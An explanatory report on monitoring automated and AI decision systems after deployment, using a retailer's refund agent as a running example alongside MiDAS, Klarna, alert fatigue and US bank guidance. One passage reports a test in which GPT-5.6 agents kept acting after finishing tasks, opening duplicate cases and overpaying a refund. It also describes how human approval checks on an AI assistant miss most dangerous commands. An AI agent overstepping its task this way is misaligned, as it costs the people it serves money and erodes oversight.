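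It also matters who bears the loss. When the refund agent's retailer pays 50 randomly chosen refused claims, it loses perhaps $2,000 and no customer is worse off. Refusing 50 valid claims to see how many customers complain would put the loss on people who are owed money. Random loan approvals fall between these two cases. The 85 borrowers who repay gain a loan they would not have had, but the 15 who default end up with debts and a damaged credit record. The lender can limit the harm by capping the amount and excluding applicants who clearly can't afford the repayments, though its estimate will then not apply to those applicants.

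Refusing to experiment can also harm patients. Those excluded from ECMO keep dying through every round of retraining because nobody tests the rule that excludes them. According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, self-fulfilling prophecies prevent people from learning even when they don't change the result. Without ECMO, a patient it would have saved has the same recorded outcome as one who would have died anyway. Since ECMO is scarce and has serious complications, a hospital may reasonably decide against allocating it at random. It can still study patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes, while allowing for the likelihood that doctors chose the more promising ones.

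## How are effects on customers, groups and later stages of the business found?

A holdout measures only the outcomes that its designers chose to compare. A refund agent may also affect the warehouse, the complaints desk or one group of customers, and its own figures can look good while it does harm there. Suppose the retailer's agent passes 500 difficult requests a month to employees, who can handle 600. The retailer then instructs it to pass on more of the cases it is unsure about, and it starts passing on 800. The agent's error rate falls because it now decides fewer hard cases. But the employees' queue grows by 200 requests a month, and after three months a customer with a difficult request waits about a month for an answer. To detect this delay, the retailer has to follow requests from arrival to final settlement and count how many are waiting and how many come back at each stage.

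### More code, fewer readers

Two 2026 studies of programmers measured this kind of effect on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which other developers can review before someone merges it. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The increase was slightly larger on the company's own measure, which counts only merged requests.

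Each reviewer's load doubled, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of the work. The company judged the programme by the number of merged pull requests, which did not show these effects on review.

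The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because many defects don't lead to such reversals, and the reversals don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and fewer people were now reading the code.

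Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI coding tools further towards the customer, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time may have been using AI privately. Three successive generations of tools together raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. With agents that write code alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741% and releases by 20%.

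Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. In the MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood adds that they calculated no effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. The researchers also examined four app marketplaces, where more new apps appeared but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. The new apps may be worse, or users may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between the two. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, which may be more valuable than another unused app.

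The number of requests the refund agent closes per hour is like the number of commits. Counting the requests that stay closed, with no appeal, card dispute or second message within 60 days, comes closer to measuring what the retailer wants.

### Alerts that staff learn to ignore

An accurate score can also fail to produce a good result because of how people use it. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicts which heart failure patients will soon return to hospital. Its area under the curve exceeded the usual threshold for acceptable performance. The oversight committee then asked how often the model's high-risk flags were correct and learned that most were wrong.

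Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will return within a month, and the model flags 70 of them and 270 of the other 900. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the area under the ROC curve is about 0.77, but only 70 of the 340 alerts, or 21%, are correct. IHI warns that a team that gets ten alerts a week and sees two of those patients return will soon stop responding, even to the correct alerts.

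IHI therefore recommends monitoring whether clinicians act on the tool's advice and whether patients benefit, as well as the model's accuracy. Checking whether clinicians act on the advice is fairly easy, because the hospital can count how many alerts lead to a phone call or an earlier appointment. Checking whether patients benefit requires linking predictions to later events in their records, which most health systems don't have the staff or money to do comprehensively. If readmissions don't fall, the count of alerts acted on helps to explain why. If staff ignored the alerts, the hospital has learned little about whether the follow-up works.

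### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. OpenAI's *Klarna* reports that in its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and did work equivalent to 700 full-time agents. It also reports that customers resolved their issues in less than 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were about as satisfied as with human agents. Euronews (2024) reported many of the same figures and noted that customers could still choose a person.

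Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always reach a human. It had only two new freelance agents at that point, and a spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski said that by November the AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025).

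Klarna maintained throughout that satisfaction had not dropped. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't deal with more complicated questions. An average satisfaction score can conceal such a problem, as these invented figures show:

| | AI assistant | Human agents |
|---|---|---|
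| Satisfied customers, simple questions | 80% | 90% |
| Satisfied customers, hard questions | 40% | 60% |
| Simple questions as a share of all questions | 90% | 50% |
| Satisfied customers overall | 76% | 75% |

The assistant does worse on both kinds of question, but it comes out slightly ahead overall because it handles more of the easy ones. Klarna's figures don't separate the two kinds, so an outsider can't tell whether the same thing happened there. The fall in repeat inquiries is also ambiguous, because customers may stop writing either when the assistant has solved their problem or when they have given up. A company could find out by contacting a random sample of customers who stopped writing a week later.

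Klarna's filing for its stock market listing put the assistant's savings at $39 million for 2024, which The Information called "pitifully small" for a system said to do the work of more than 800 people. Customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. This increase is consistent with the claimed savings, because the number of active users had grown by 32% and the cost per user had fallen by about 10%. How much of that fall came from the assistant depends on what Klarna would have spent without it, which only Klarna can estimate.

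### What complaints and appeals reveal

Complaints and appeals can expose effects that nobody planned to measure, but they give a distorted count. Suppose the refund agent refuses 2,000 requests in a month. Customers appeal 100 of the refusals, and the retailer reverses 60. Reviewers then re-examine a random sample of 200 from all 2,000 refusals and find that 12 were wrong. This 6% error rate implies about 120 wrongful refusals in total, so the appeals revealed about half of them.

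Appeals can make the problem here look smaller or larger than it is, depending on which figure a manager or critic cites. The 60 reversals undercount the errors because many people with a good case never appeal. The 60% reversal rate is ten times the real error rate because people with a good case are more likely to appeal than people without one.

The estimate of 120 is rough. With 12 errors in 200 files, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 200, so the appeals may have revealed as few as 30% of the wrongful refusals or almost 90%. The retailer can cut the standard error by about 30% at the same cost. Because it already knows the results of the 100 appeals, it can draw all 200 files from the other 1,900 refusals and add the errors it estimates there to the 60 it has found.

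People who appeal also tend to have more money at stake, more time and a better command of the language than those who don't. If the agent wrongly refuses 50 fluent English speakers and 50 customers who struggle with English, 35 of the first group might appeal but only 10 of the second. The appeals would then make it look as if fluent speakers were wrongly refused more often. The number of appeals can also change when the agent hasn't, for example if a new appeal button doubles it or a longer form halves it.

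Employees report incidents that strike them as odd, and many stop once they see that nothing is done about their reports, so a month with few reports may be a bad sign. The retailer shouldn't use the number of reports as an error rate. Each report is more useful as a starting point for finding similar cases. If one customer complains that the agent deducted a voucher twice, the retailer can search its ledger for every refund that involved a voucher and may find 300 more double deductions, most of which the customers never noticed.

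### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had warnings of this kind for many months. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to identify fraud by benefit claimants and set penalties. The system issued demands for repayment plus penalties of up to four times the original sum, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016), and some people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

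Most of the accusations were wrong, though the share depends on which cases one counts. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first, partial review had found errors in 93% of the cases it examined. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes the full review, which covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also involved an investigator, or about 70% overall. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

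One cause was that the system averaged wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks. The average is $500 a week for the whole quarter, so the person appears to have been working while claiming. This averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in a batch of cases that the agency reviewed in early 2017, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Another cause may have been a failed transfer of data into the new system. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

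The clearest signal came from appeals. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, FOX 17 reported, citing the state audit. The backlog of appeals of all kinds passed 26,000 in April 2015. The fund that received penalties and interest also grew, from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public. Together with the judges' decisions, this growth suggested that the state was collecting money from people who had not committed fraud, although the growth alone could have looked like success in catching fraud.

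The small number of appeals was no reassurance either. The agency counted 4,955 cases resolved on appeal, about 7% of the total. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time.

Checking ten random files might have revealed the problem in the first month. If 85% of findings are wrong, a sample of that size will include at least six wrong ones 99% of the time. But this assumes the reviewers recognise a wrong finding. A reviewer who followed the agency's practice of averaging wages would have approved many of these files, and the practice ended only when the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An organisation can't discover that its policy is wrong by grading decisions against that policy,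 which is why it was valuable to have decisions from judges outside the agency.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but didn't finish its review until August 2017. By then it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In the early 2017 batch, it owed a refund in 13% of the reversed cases, and in many of the others it had never collected the penalty. Refunds in 2017 were of limited use to people who had been unable to pay their rent in 2014. The false findings had also affected the state's finances, as the legislature had taken $10 million from the penalty fund in late 2016 to help balance the budget.

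### Differences between groups

MiDAS was wrong so often that its average error rate alone was alarming, but a fault that affects only one group can leave the average within its limit. Suppose the refund agent gets 3% of 10,000 decisions wrong, but 8% of the 1,000 decisions about customers who write in a second language. That group accounts for 80 of the 300 errors. The other 9,000 decisions contain 220 errors, a rate of 2.4%, so customers in the smaller group are more than three times as likely to get a wrong decision.

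The monthly sample of 400 reviews probably wouldn't reveal this. About 40 would concern the smaller group, and reviewers would find around three errors there, compared with one if the group had the same error rate as everyone else. That difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the retailer needs about 250 reviews from each group, so it might spend one month's budget on this comparison and repeat it twice a year.

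A business should count wrong payments and wrongful refusals separately within each group, because the same 3% error rate can mean mostly undeserved refunds in one group and mostly refusals of valid claims in another. The choice of which outcome to measure matters just as much. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this for an algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their health.

The retailer can also compare groups that aren't made up of people, such as products, regions, couriers and times of day. A similar comparison at the company that He and colleagues studied showed that adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in newer parts of the code but by only 12% in older parts, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. Each extra comparison raises the chance of a false alarm, so it makes sense to choose in advance a few groups where there is a plausible reason for the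 agent to do badly, and to confirm any other finding on new cases.

### The four-fifths ratio

A common first check compares how often different groups get a favourable decision. American regulators adopted the four-fifths ratio in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring, and people now apply it to other decisions too. It divides a group's approval rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a lender approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, the ratio is

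45% / 60% = 0.75.

This is below 0.80, so the lender should investigate. The second group would need an approval rate of at least 48% to pass.

The ratio doesn't measure whether the decisions were right. The 15-point gap might come from a real difference in ability to repay, from biased data or from a mistake in the model, and the lender has to compare the groups' error rates to find out. Equal approval rates don't show that the decisions were right either, because a lender could approve 50% of each group while refusing the best applicants in one of them.

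The result of comparing groups also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 94% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, which looks acceptable. But the lender refuses 2% of the first group and 6% of the second, three times the rate. When most decisions favour the customer, comparing refusals is more informative.

In a small group, one decision can change whether the ratio passes. If the second group has 20 applicants, 9 approvals give a rate of 45% and a ratio of 0.75, while 10 approvals give 50% and 0.83. Even if everyone has the same 60% chance of approval, a group of 20 will fall below the four-fifths line about 13% of the time. In large groups, the ratio can pass even when the gap is almost impossible by chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group and approval rates of 60% and 50%, for example, the ratio is still 0.83. The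 lender should therefore report the difference in approval rates, with a confidence interval, alongside the ratio, and combine several months of data for small groups.

Many organisations can't calculate the ratio at all because they don't know who belongs to which group. A retailer rarely records customers' ethnicity or disabilities, and those who volunteer the information may not resemble those who don't. Some analysts guess membership from names and addresses, but wrong guesses mix the groups and make them look more alike. Suppose the lender's two groups are equally large and 80% of the guesses about each are right, regardless of the lender's decision. The apparent approval rates are then

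0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%

and

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%.

The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so the lender passes a test it would fail with correct data. The lender can estimate and correct this error if it has checked its guesses on a sample of people whose group it knows.

The retailer can run another test without knowing which group any customer belongs to. It takes 500 past refund requests, changes only the customer's name or the fluency of the message, and runs both versions several times through a copy of the agent. If the agent refuses the altered version more often, the change in name or wording caused the extra refusals. This test misses unfairness from other causes. For example, the agent might be more likely to refuse claims from districts where a courier often loses parcels and where most residents belong to one group.

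## What should happen when a limit is crossed or a component changes?

An alarm helps customers only once somebody acts on it. Suppose that on March 1 one of the retailer's couriers starts putting each parcel's collection date in the delivery date field. The agent then starts the 30-day period for damage claims too early and refuses some customers who claimed in time. This courier carries a fifth of the orders, and the fault causes 10 wrongful refusals a day, which raises the error rate from 2% to 5%. At $200 each, these refusals cost $2,000 a day. By the end of the month, reviewers have found 21 wrong decisions in their sample of 400, above the 17 at which the retailer investigates. They can see the errors because they look parcels up on the courier's website, where the dates are right.

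| Stage | Who acts | What the retailer must already have logged |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Reviewers who didn't grade the first sample | Each grade, its reviewer, the policy version, the sampling method |
| Contain the harm | The refund manager, without waiting for approval | The agent's current limits; restorable copies of earlier versions |
| Find the cause | Engineers and experienced refund staff | Traces, the data as the agent saw them, the date of every change |
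| Repair it | The owner of the faulty part, here the data team | The intended meaning of each data field |
| Re-test | Reviewers, with the head of risk approving the return to normal | Test cases with agreed answers |
| Correct past decisions | Customer service and finance | Each decision, its reason, the sum, the customer's contact details |

To check the alarm, the new reviewers regrade the 21 cases, mixed with 20 that passed, and 50 cases from February. If they find far more errors in the February cases than the first reviewers did, the grading standard has probably changed and the agent may be fine. The regrading takes about a day.

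The manager can restrict the agent before finding out whether the alarm is real. If the agent can still pay claims but must pass every refusal to an employee, the extra work costs about $190 a day. The possible loss is $2,000 a day, so the restriction is worthwhile even if there is only a 10% chance that the alarm is real.

A 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the investigating. In this example, 13 of the 21 errors are refusals for lateness, and the same courier carried all 13 parcels. The log has to keep the dates the agent saw, because the courier may correct its records in April, and the March refusals would then look inexplicable. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision, which would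 let the engineers rule out a new model version as the cause within minutes.

The data team then corrects the field and adds a check that raises an alarm if a courier's collection and delivery dates suddenly start to match. The check matters as much as the correction. *AIR* (2026) tested a system for handling incidents with AI agents and found that incidents recurred significantly more often without the step that writes a new rule after each one.

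Once the retailer knows which claims to check, it can re-test with a small sample. In March the agent refused about 700 claims on this courier's parcels, and some 300 of those refusals were wrong. If the repair only partly worked and 10% of refusals are still wrong because of the dates, a sample of 50 new refusals has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong refusal.

### Ways to contain the harm

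The costs below assume that an employee takes five minutes over a request, as in grading.

| Measure | Cost | Effect on the March fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits: the agent may pay but not refuse | $190 a day | Ends the wrongful refusals |
| People decide every request | $830 a day, or 28 hours of work | Ends them |
| Return to an earlier version | Little, apart from the improvements since then | None, because the old version reads the same wrong dates |
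| Full stop | 333 more customers waiting each day | Ends them by making everybody wait |

*MI9* (2025), a proposed system for controlling agents while they run, stops an agent completely only when milder steps fail to contain a critical violation. That approach suits the March fault, but an agent that is sending money to strangers' accounts should be stopped at once, because the retailer may never get the money back.

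Returning to an earlier version is the obvious response when trouble starts just after a release, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore combines the return to an earlier version with compensating actions, such as reclaiming a duplicate payment. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that restoring an old prompt may not be enough, because the agent's memory, its tools and the data formats may also have changed. It recommends testing the whole procedure in advance.

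Many plans fall back on sending everything to people, which may fail. The retailer's employees can handle 600 difficult requests a month, and the plan would give them 10,000. After two years of seeing only the requests the agent passes on, experienced staff may also have partly forgotten the ordinary rules, and newer staff may never have applied them. To keep employees in practice, the retailer could have them decide 200 random requests a month without seeing the agent's answer. This would cost about $500 and also keep the human baseline up to date. It wouldn't increase the number of requests employees can handle, so the retailer would still have to decide which ones they would take first and who could help them.

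### Automatic retraining

Some organisations let software respond to an alarm by retraining the model on recent cases. This is quick, and it is the right remedy when the cases themselves have changed. If electronics now make up half of all requests, a model trained on more electronics requests will probably do better. In card fraud, tactics can change within weeks, so a model may be out of date before a committee can meet to review it.

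Retraining treats every fault as a change in the world, so it can hide errors in the data. Suppose a model scores each claim for the refund agent, and the retailer retrains it on the reviewers' grades from March. The model learns that claims on this courier's parcels are usually valid even if they look a few days late. The error rate returns to 2% and the alarm stops, but the dates are still wrong for everyone else who uses them, such as the team that fines couriers for slow deliveries. When the courier corrects its feed in June, the agent starts paying claims that really are late. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores to match observed rates, can hide the fault in the same way. Raising all the scores for this courier's parcels would also lead the agent to pay some weak claims unrelated to dates.

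Automatic updating also depends on the evaluator that judges whether the new model is better. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* simulated agents that proposed ten updates to themselves, with an evaluator that could overrate the updates. Adopting the updates that looked good did no harm when the evaluator overrated them slightly or not at all, but did harm in 2,997 of 3,000 runs when it overrated them strongly. A stricter adoption rule did no harm in any run, but with the smallest samples its statistical power was only 53–76%, so it would often have missed real improvements.

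A reasonable compromise is to let software retrain the model but not release it. Someone first checks the incoming data for faults, and the retrained model must then pass the same tests as any other new version. The case for automatic release is stronger when reliable true labels arrive within days and a bad update is easy to reverse.

### Correcting past decisions

Repairing the feed doesn't refund the 300 or so customers whom the agent wrongly refused in March. The retailer can find them by listing every refusal for lateness on this courier's parcels since March 1 and recalculating each one with the right date. It should also check some refusals from February, in case the fault began before March. Refunding these customers at $40 each would cost about $12,000. If the retailer waited for appeals instead, it might refund only half of them.

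The wrong decisions may have affected other data. A refusal for lateness, for example, may have raised a customer's fraud score or entered the training data as a correct decision. If the retailer pays the refund but doesn't correct the fraud score, it may refuse the same customer again in May. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that recovery has to cover everything derived from the faulty data, and that investigators should preserve the evidence before deleting anything.

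*When Algorithms Fail* argues that even a complete reversal may not repair the harm. The late MiDAS refunds are one example. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that responses to AI harms often lack clear accountability and offer limited support to the people affected. If someone is owed a $40 refund, it is probably enough to pay it without being asked, apologize, and add a small extra sum. If people may have lost a home or a job, someone has to ask each of them what happened.

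Delay also makes errors more expensive to correct. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged incomes to demand repayment of welfare benefits, led to a class action that the government settled in 2020. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the government's repayments at nearly two billion dollars and notes that people had struggled to get a human to listen to them.

### When a supplier replaces the model

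Some changes are scheduled, because suppliers retire old models and their customers have to switch. A model can also change while keeping the same name. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task.

Many users don't replace a model before it is retired. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to open-source applications that used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of moves away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. Longer notice seemed to help. For Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of moves were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice. In 8% of the moves, the application had failed silently. For example, one that identified dog breeds had answered "Golden Retriever" every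 time. Businesses may do better, since nobody depends on many of the open-source projects.

Switching to a new model in time can still make some results worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions from three tests, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three tests, but 5% to 8% of the questions got reliably worse answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single measure, such as the model's confidence, that predicts which cases will get worse. The retailer therefore has to test the new model on its own cases.

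The evidence closest to the refund workflow comes from Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*. Toloka, which sells AI testing, ran 711 simulated business tasks five times each and checked the final state of the database. The four versions of GPT-5.6 it tested all did worse than GPT-5.5, by 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points, although they led on most public tests of agents. They often took the right action and then kept going, for example by opening a duplicate case. In one run the agent calculated that a customer was due $662 and then refunded $697. Toloka tested the models months apart, so it can't rule out that a hidden change in OpenAI's service affected the results. Eleven other upgrades all improved results on the same tasks, so a new version is usually better, but one that is worse can lose the company money.

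### Testing a new version

The first check uses a fixed set of regression cases, which are past requests with agreed answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including earlier failures and rerunning the set whenever the model, the prompt or the main documents change. Suppose the retailer keeps 300 such cases, and the new version fails 12 that the old one passed but passes 4 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur about 4% of the time, which is a reason to read the 12 cases before going further. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose release gates that block an update unless it meets standards set beforehand. For refunds, one standard could be that no run sends money to a different account.

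*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at the software company Verint, whose system for answering customer-support questions handles 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven candidates to replace its old model had passed the company's internal vetting, but two couldn't reliably produce the required format. Three assessors graded 146 answers by hand to measure how accurate AI judges were, and the company then used a judge to compare the remaining candidates with the old model. Even the best judge accepted about 38% of wrong answers to the company's own questions. After allowing for the judge's errors, one of the two models chosen was an estimated 4.9 percentage points better than the old one, with a range of 0.2 to 10.1. The company needed to know whether the new model was worse, and this result showed that it probably wasn't.

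Next, the retailer can run the new version alongside the old one on every live request, but act only on the old version's decisions. Suppose the two disagree on 300 of a month's 10,000 requests. Reviewers grade only those, without knowing which version gave which answer, and find the old version right in 180 and the new one right in 120. The new version would have made 60 more errors, raising the error rate from 2% to 2.6%. Reviewing the 300 cases takes 25 hours, whereas detecting such a small difference from separate random samples would take thousands of reviews. But a parallel run can't test how customers would respond to the new version's decisions, and it may miss faults that arise after real payments because the new version's payments are only simulated.

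The last step is to release the new version to a small share of customers. If it handles a random 5% of requests and errs in 6% of them, the retailer makes 20 extra errors in a month, compared with 400 if it handled every request. Reviewers can grade all 500 decisions in 42 hours. A fault that affects one request in 2,000 would still probably not appear, so the retailer should raise the share in steps and keep the old version available. The old version can stay available only until the supplier's shutdown date, which is a good reason to start months earlier.

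### Alarms that people stop heeding

Every step so far relies on people taking alarms seriously, and they do so less when there are too many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 clinicians in and around New York responded to 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the months. The study was observational, but its results suggest cutting repeated reminders first. According to *Using shared clinical decision support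 to reduce adverse drug events*, one hospital's system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and introduced more selective rules, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

Requests for approval wear people down in a similar way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its programming assistant's requests to take an action. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6% of them blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Even so, a retailer that relies on employees to approve refunds above $200 should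 find out how many improper refund requests they catch. It can plant errors to measure this, as in grading.

The retailer can group alarms with the same cause into one incident with a named owner, and record what people did about each alarm. If a chart's last ten alarms led to no action, the retailer should change the chart's threshold or switch the chart off.

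## What do laws and supervisors ask for?

The retailer can decide which charts to keep, because hardly any law specifies how a shop must monitor a refund agent. Banks, insurers and makers of credit-scoring software have less freedom. Supervisors ask them how they know their systems still work, and some laws require them to check. The laws and guidance vary in whether they are binding or advisory, and in whether they call for evidence of what happened to customers or only a monitoring process.

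### Model risk guidance for American banks

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. On April 17, 2026, they issued the guidance on model risk that recommends "effective challenge" by independent experts. This guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13, replaced SR 11-7, issued in 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

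The Federal Reserve's guidance describes outcomes analysis as a way to judge a model's performance against its objectives and business use. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 4% of 5,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, the count would rarely differ from 200 by more than about 28 by chance, so either the model underestimated the risk or an event such as a recession affected many borrowers at once. If the bank had set its own threshold at 220 defaults, the guidance suggests that it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

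Ongoing monitoring means evaluating how closely a model's performance matches expectations when products, clients, data or markets change. If the lender starts taking applications through car dealers, it can compare the new applicants with the old ones immediately and count missed first payments within weeks. Monitoring can include outcomes analysis, but the final default figures come much later. The agencies recommend both ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis for models that a bank buys from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

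The guidance defines models as quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes fixed rules without such a basis. A bank could therefore validate a credit score thoroughly and pay little attention to the rule that turns the score into a refusal. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, but a bank's records show no loss when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Other laws, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, give that applicant some protection. The Act forbids discrimination and requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

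The agencies state that this guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies therefore wouldn't criticise a bank just for skipping outcomes analysis, but they could act if an unchecked model led it to lend recklessly. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to matter to smaller banks only if they are unusually exposed to model risk.

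Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and passes the income figure to a statistical credit score. The guidance covers the score but not the language model. But the agencies write that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. An examiner could also raise errors in reading the payslips indirectly, since the agencies ask banks to assess the quality of a model's inputs.

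The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request asks the public for evidence and opinions, and can come before new guidance. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) described the planned request in May as a sign that formal guidance was coming. The request was still only planned in June, according to Quartz (2026), and the agencies do not seem to have issued it since.

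### The examiners' framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC addressed part of the gap on November 4, 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework for its bank examiners. The term "Super Intelligence" follows an executive order published a month earlier. The OCC uses it for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it includes ordinary customer service chatbots. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

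The framework's sixteen components cover areas such as permitted use, privacy, performance monitoring and testing. The OCC considers it most applicable to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance already covers other models. Examiners can use it to decide what to ask about, and the answers they look for should depend on how much harm a failure could do.

A bank may base its risk classification of an AI system on the possible consequences, how much power the system has to act, and how closely people oversee it. The system's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision can be reversed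 and how it affects customers. Suppose a bank uses the same language model in two agents, one that refunds card fees of up to $40 and one that freezes accounts it suspects of fraud. A wrong refund costs the bank little and is easy to correct, but a wrongly frozen account can leave someone unable to pay the rent. These factors put the second agent in a higher tier. The OCC's method for assigning tiers is only illustrative, so a bank can use its own.

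The performance-monitoring component suggests basing measures, thresholds, reporting and escalation on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how much its results normally vary and how fast the system changes. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, such as a transfer to a stranger's account. Since random samples usually miss such events, a bank would also need an automatic check on every transfer.

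A bank may set the scope, rigour and frequency of its tests, and the independence of the testers, according to how material the use is. For more consequential or autonomous uses, it may also test whether it can detect a failure, suspend the system and remedy any harm to customers. If the bank plans to send all requests to staff during a failure, such a test could show whether it has enough staff to handle them.

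The OCC's framework for examiners sets no requirements for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks also don't have to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Still, Morrison Foerster regards the framework as a useful indication of what examiners may consider, and a bank with an examination due would be unwise to ignore it.

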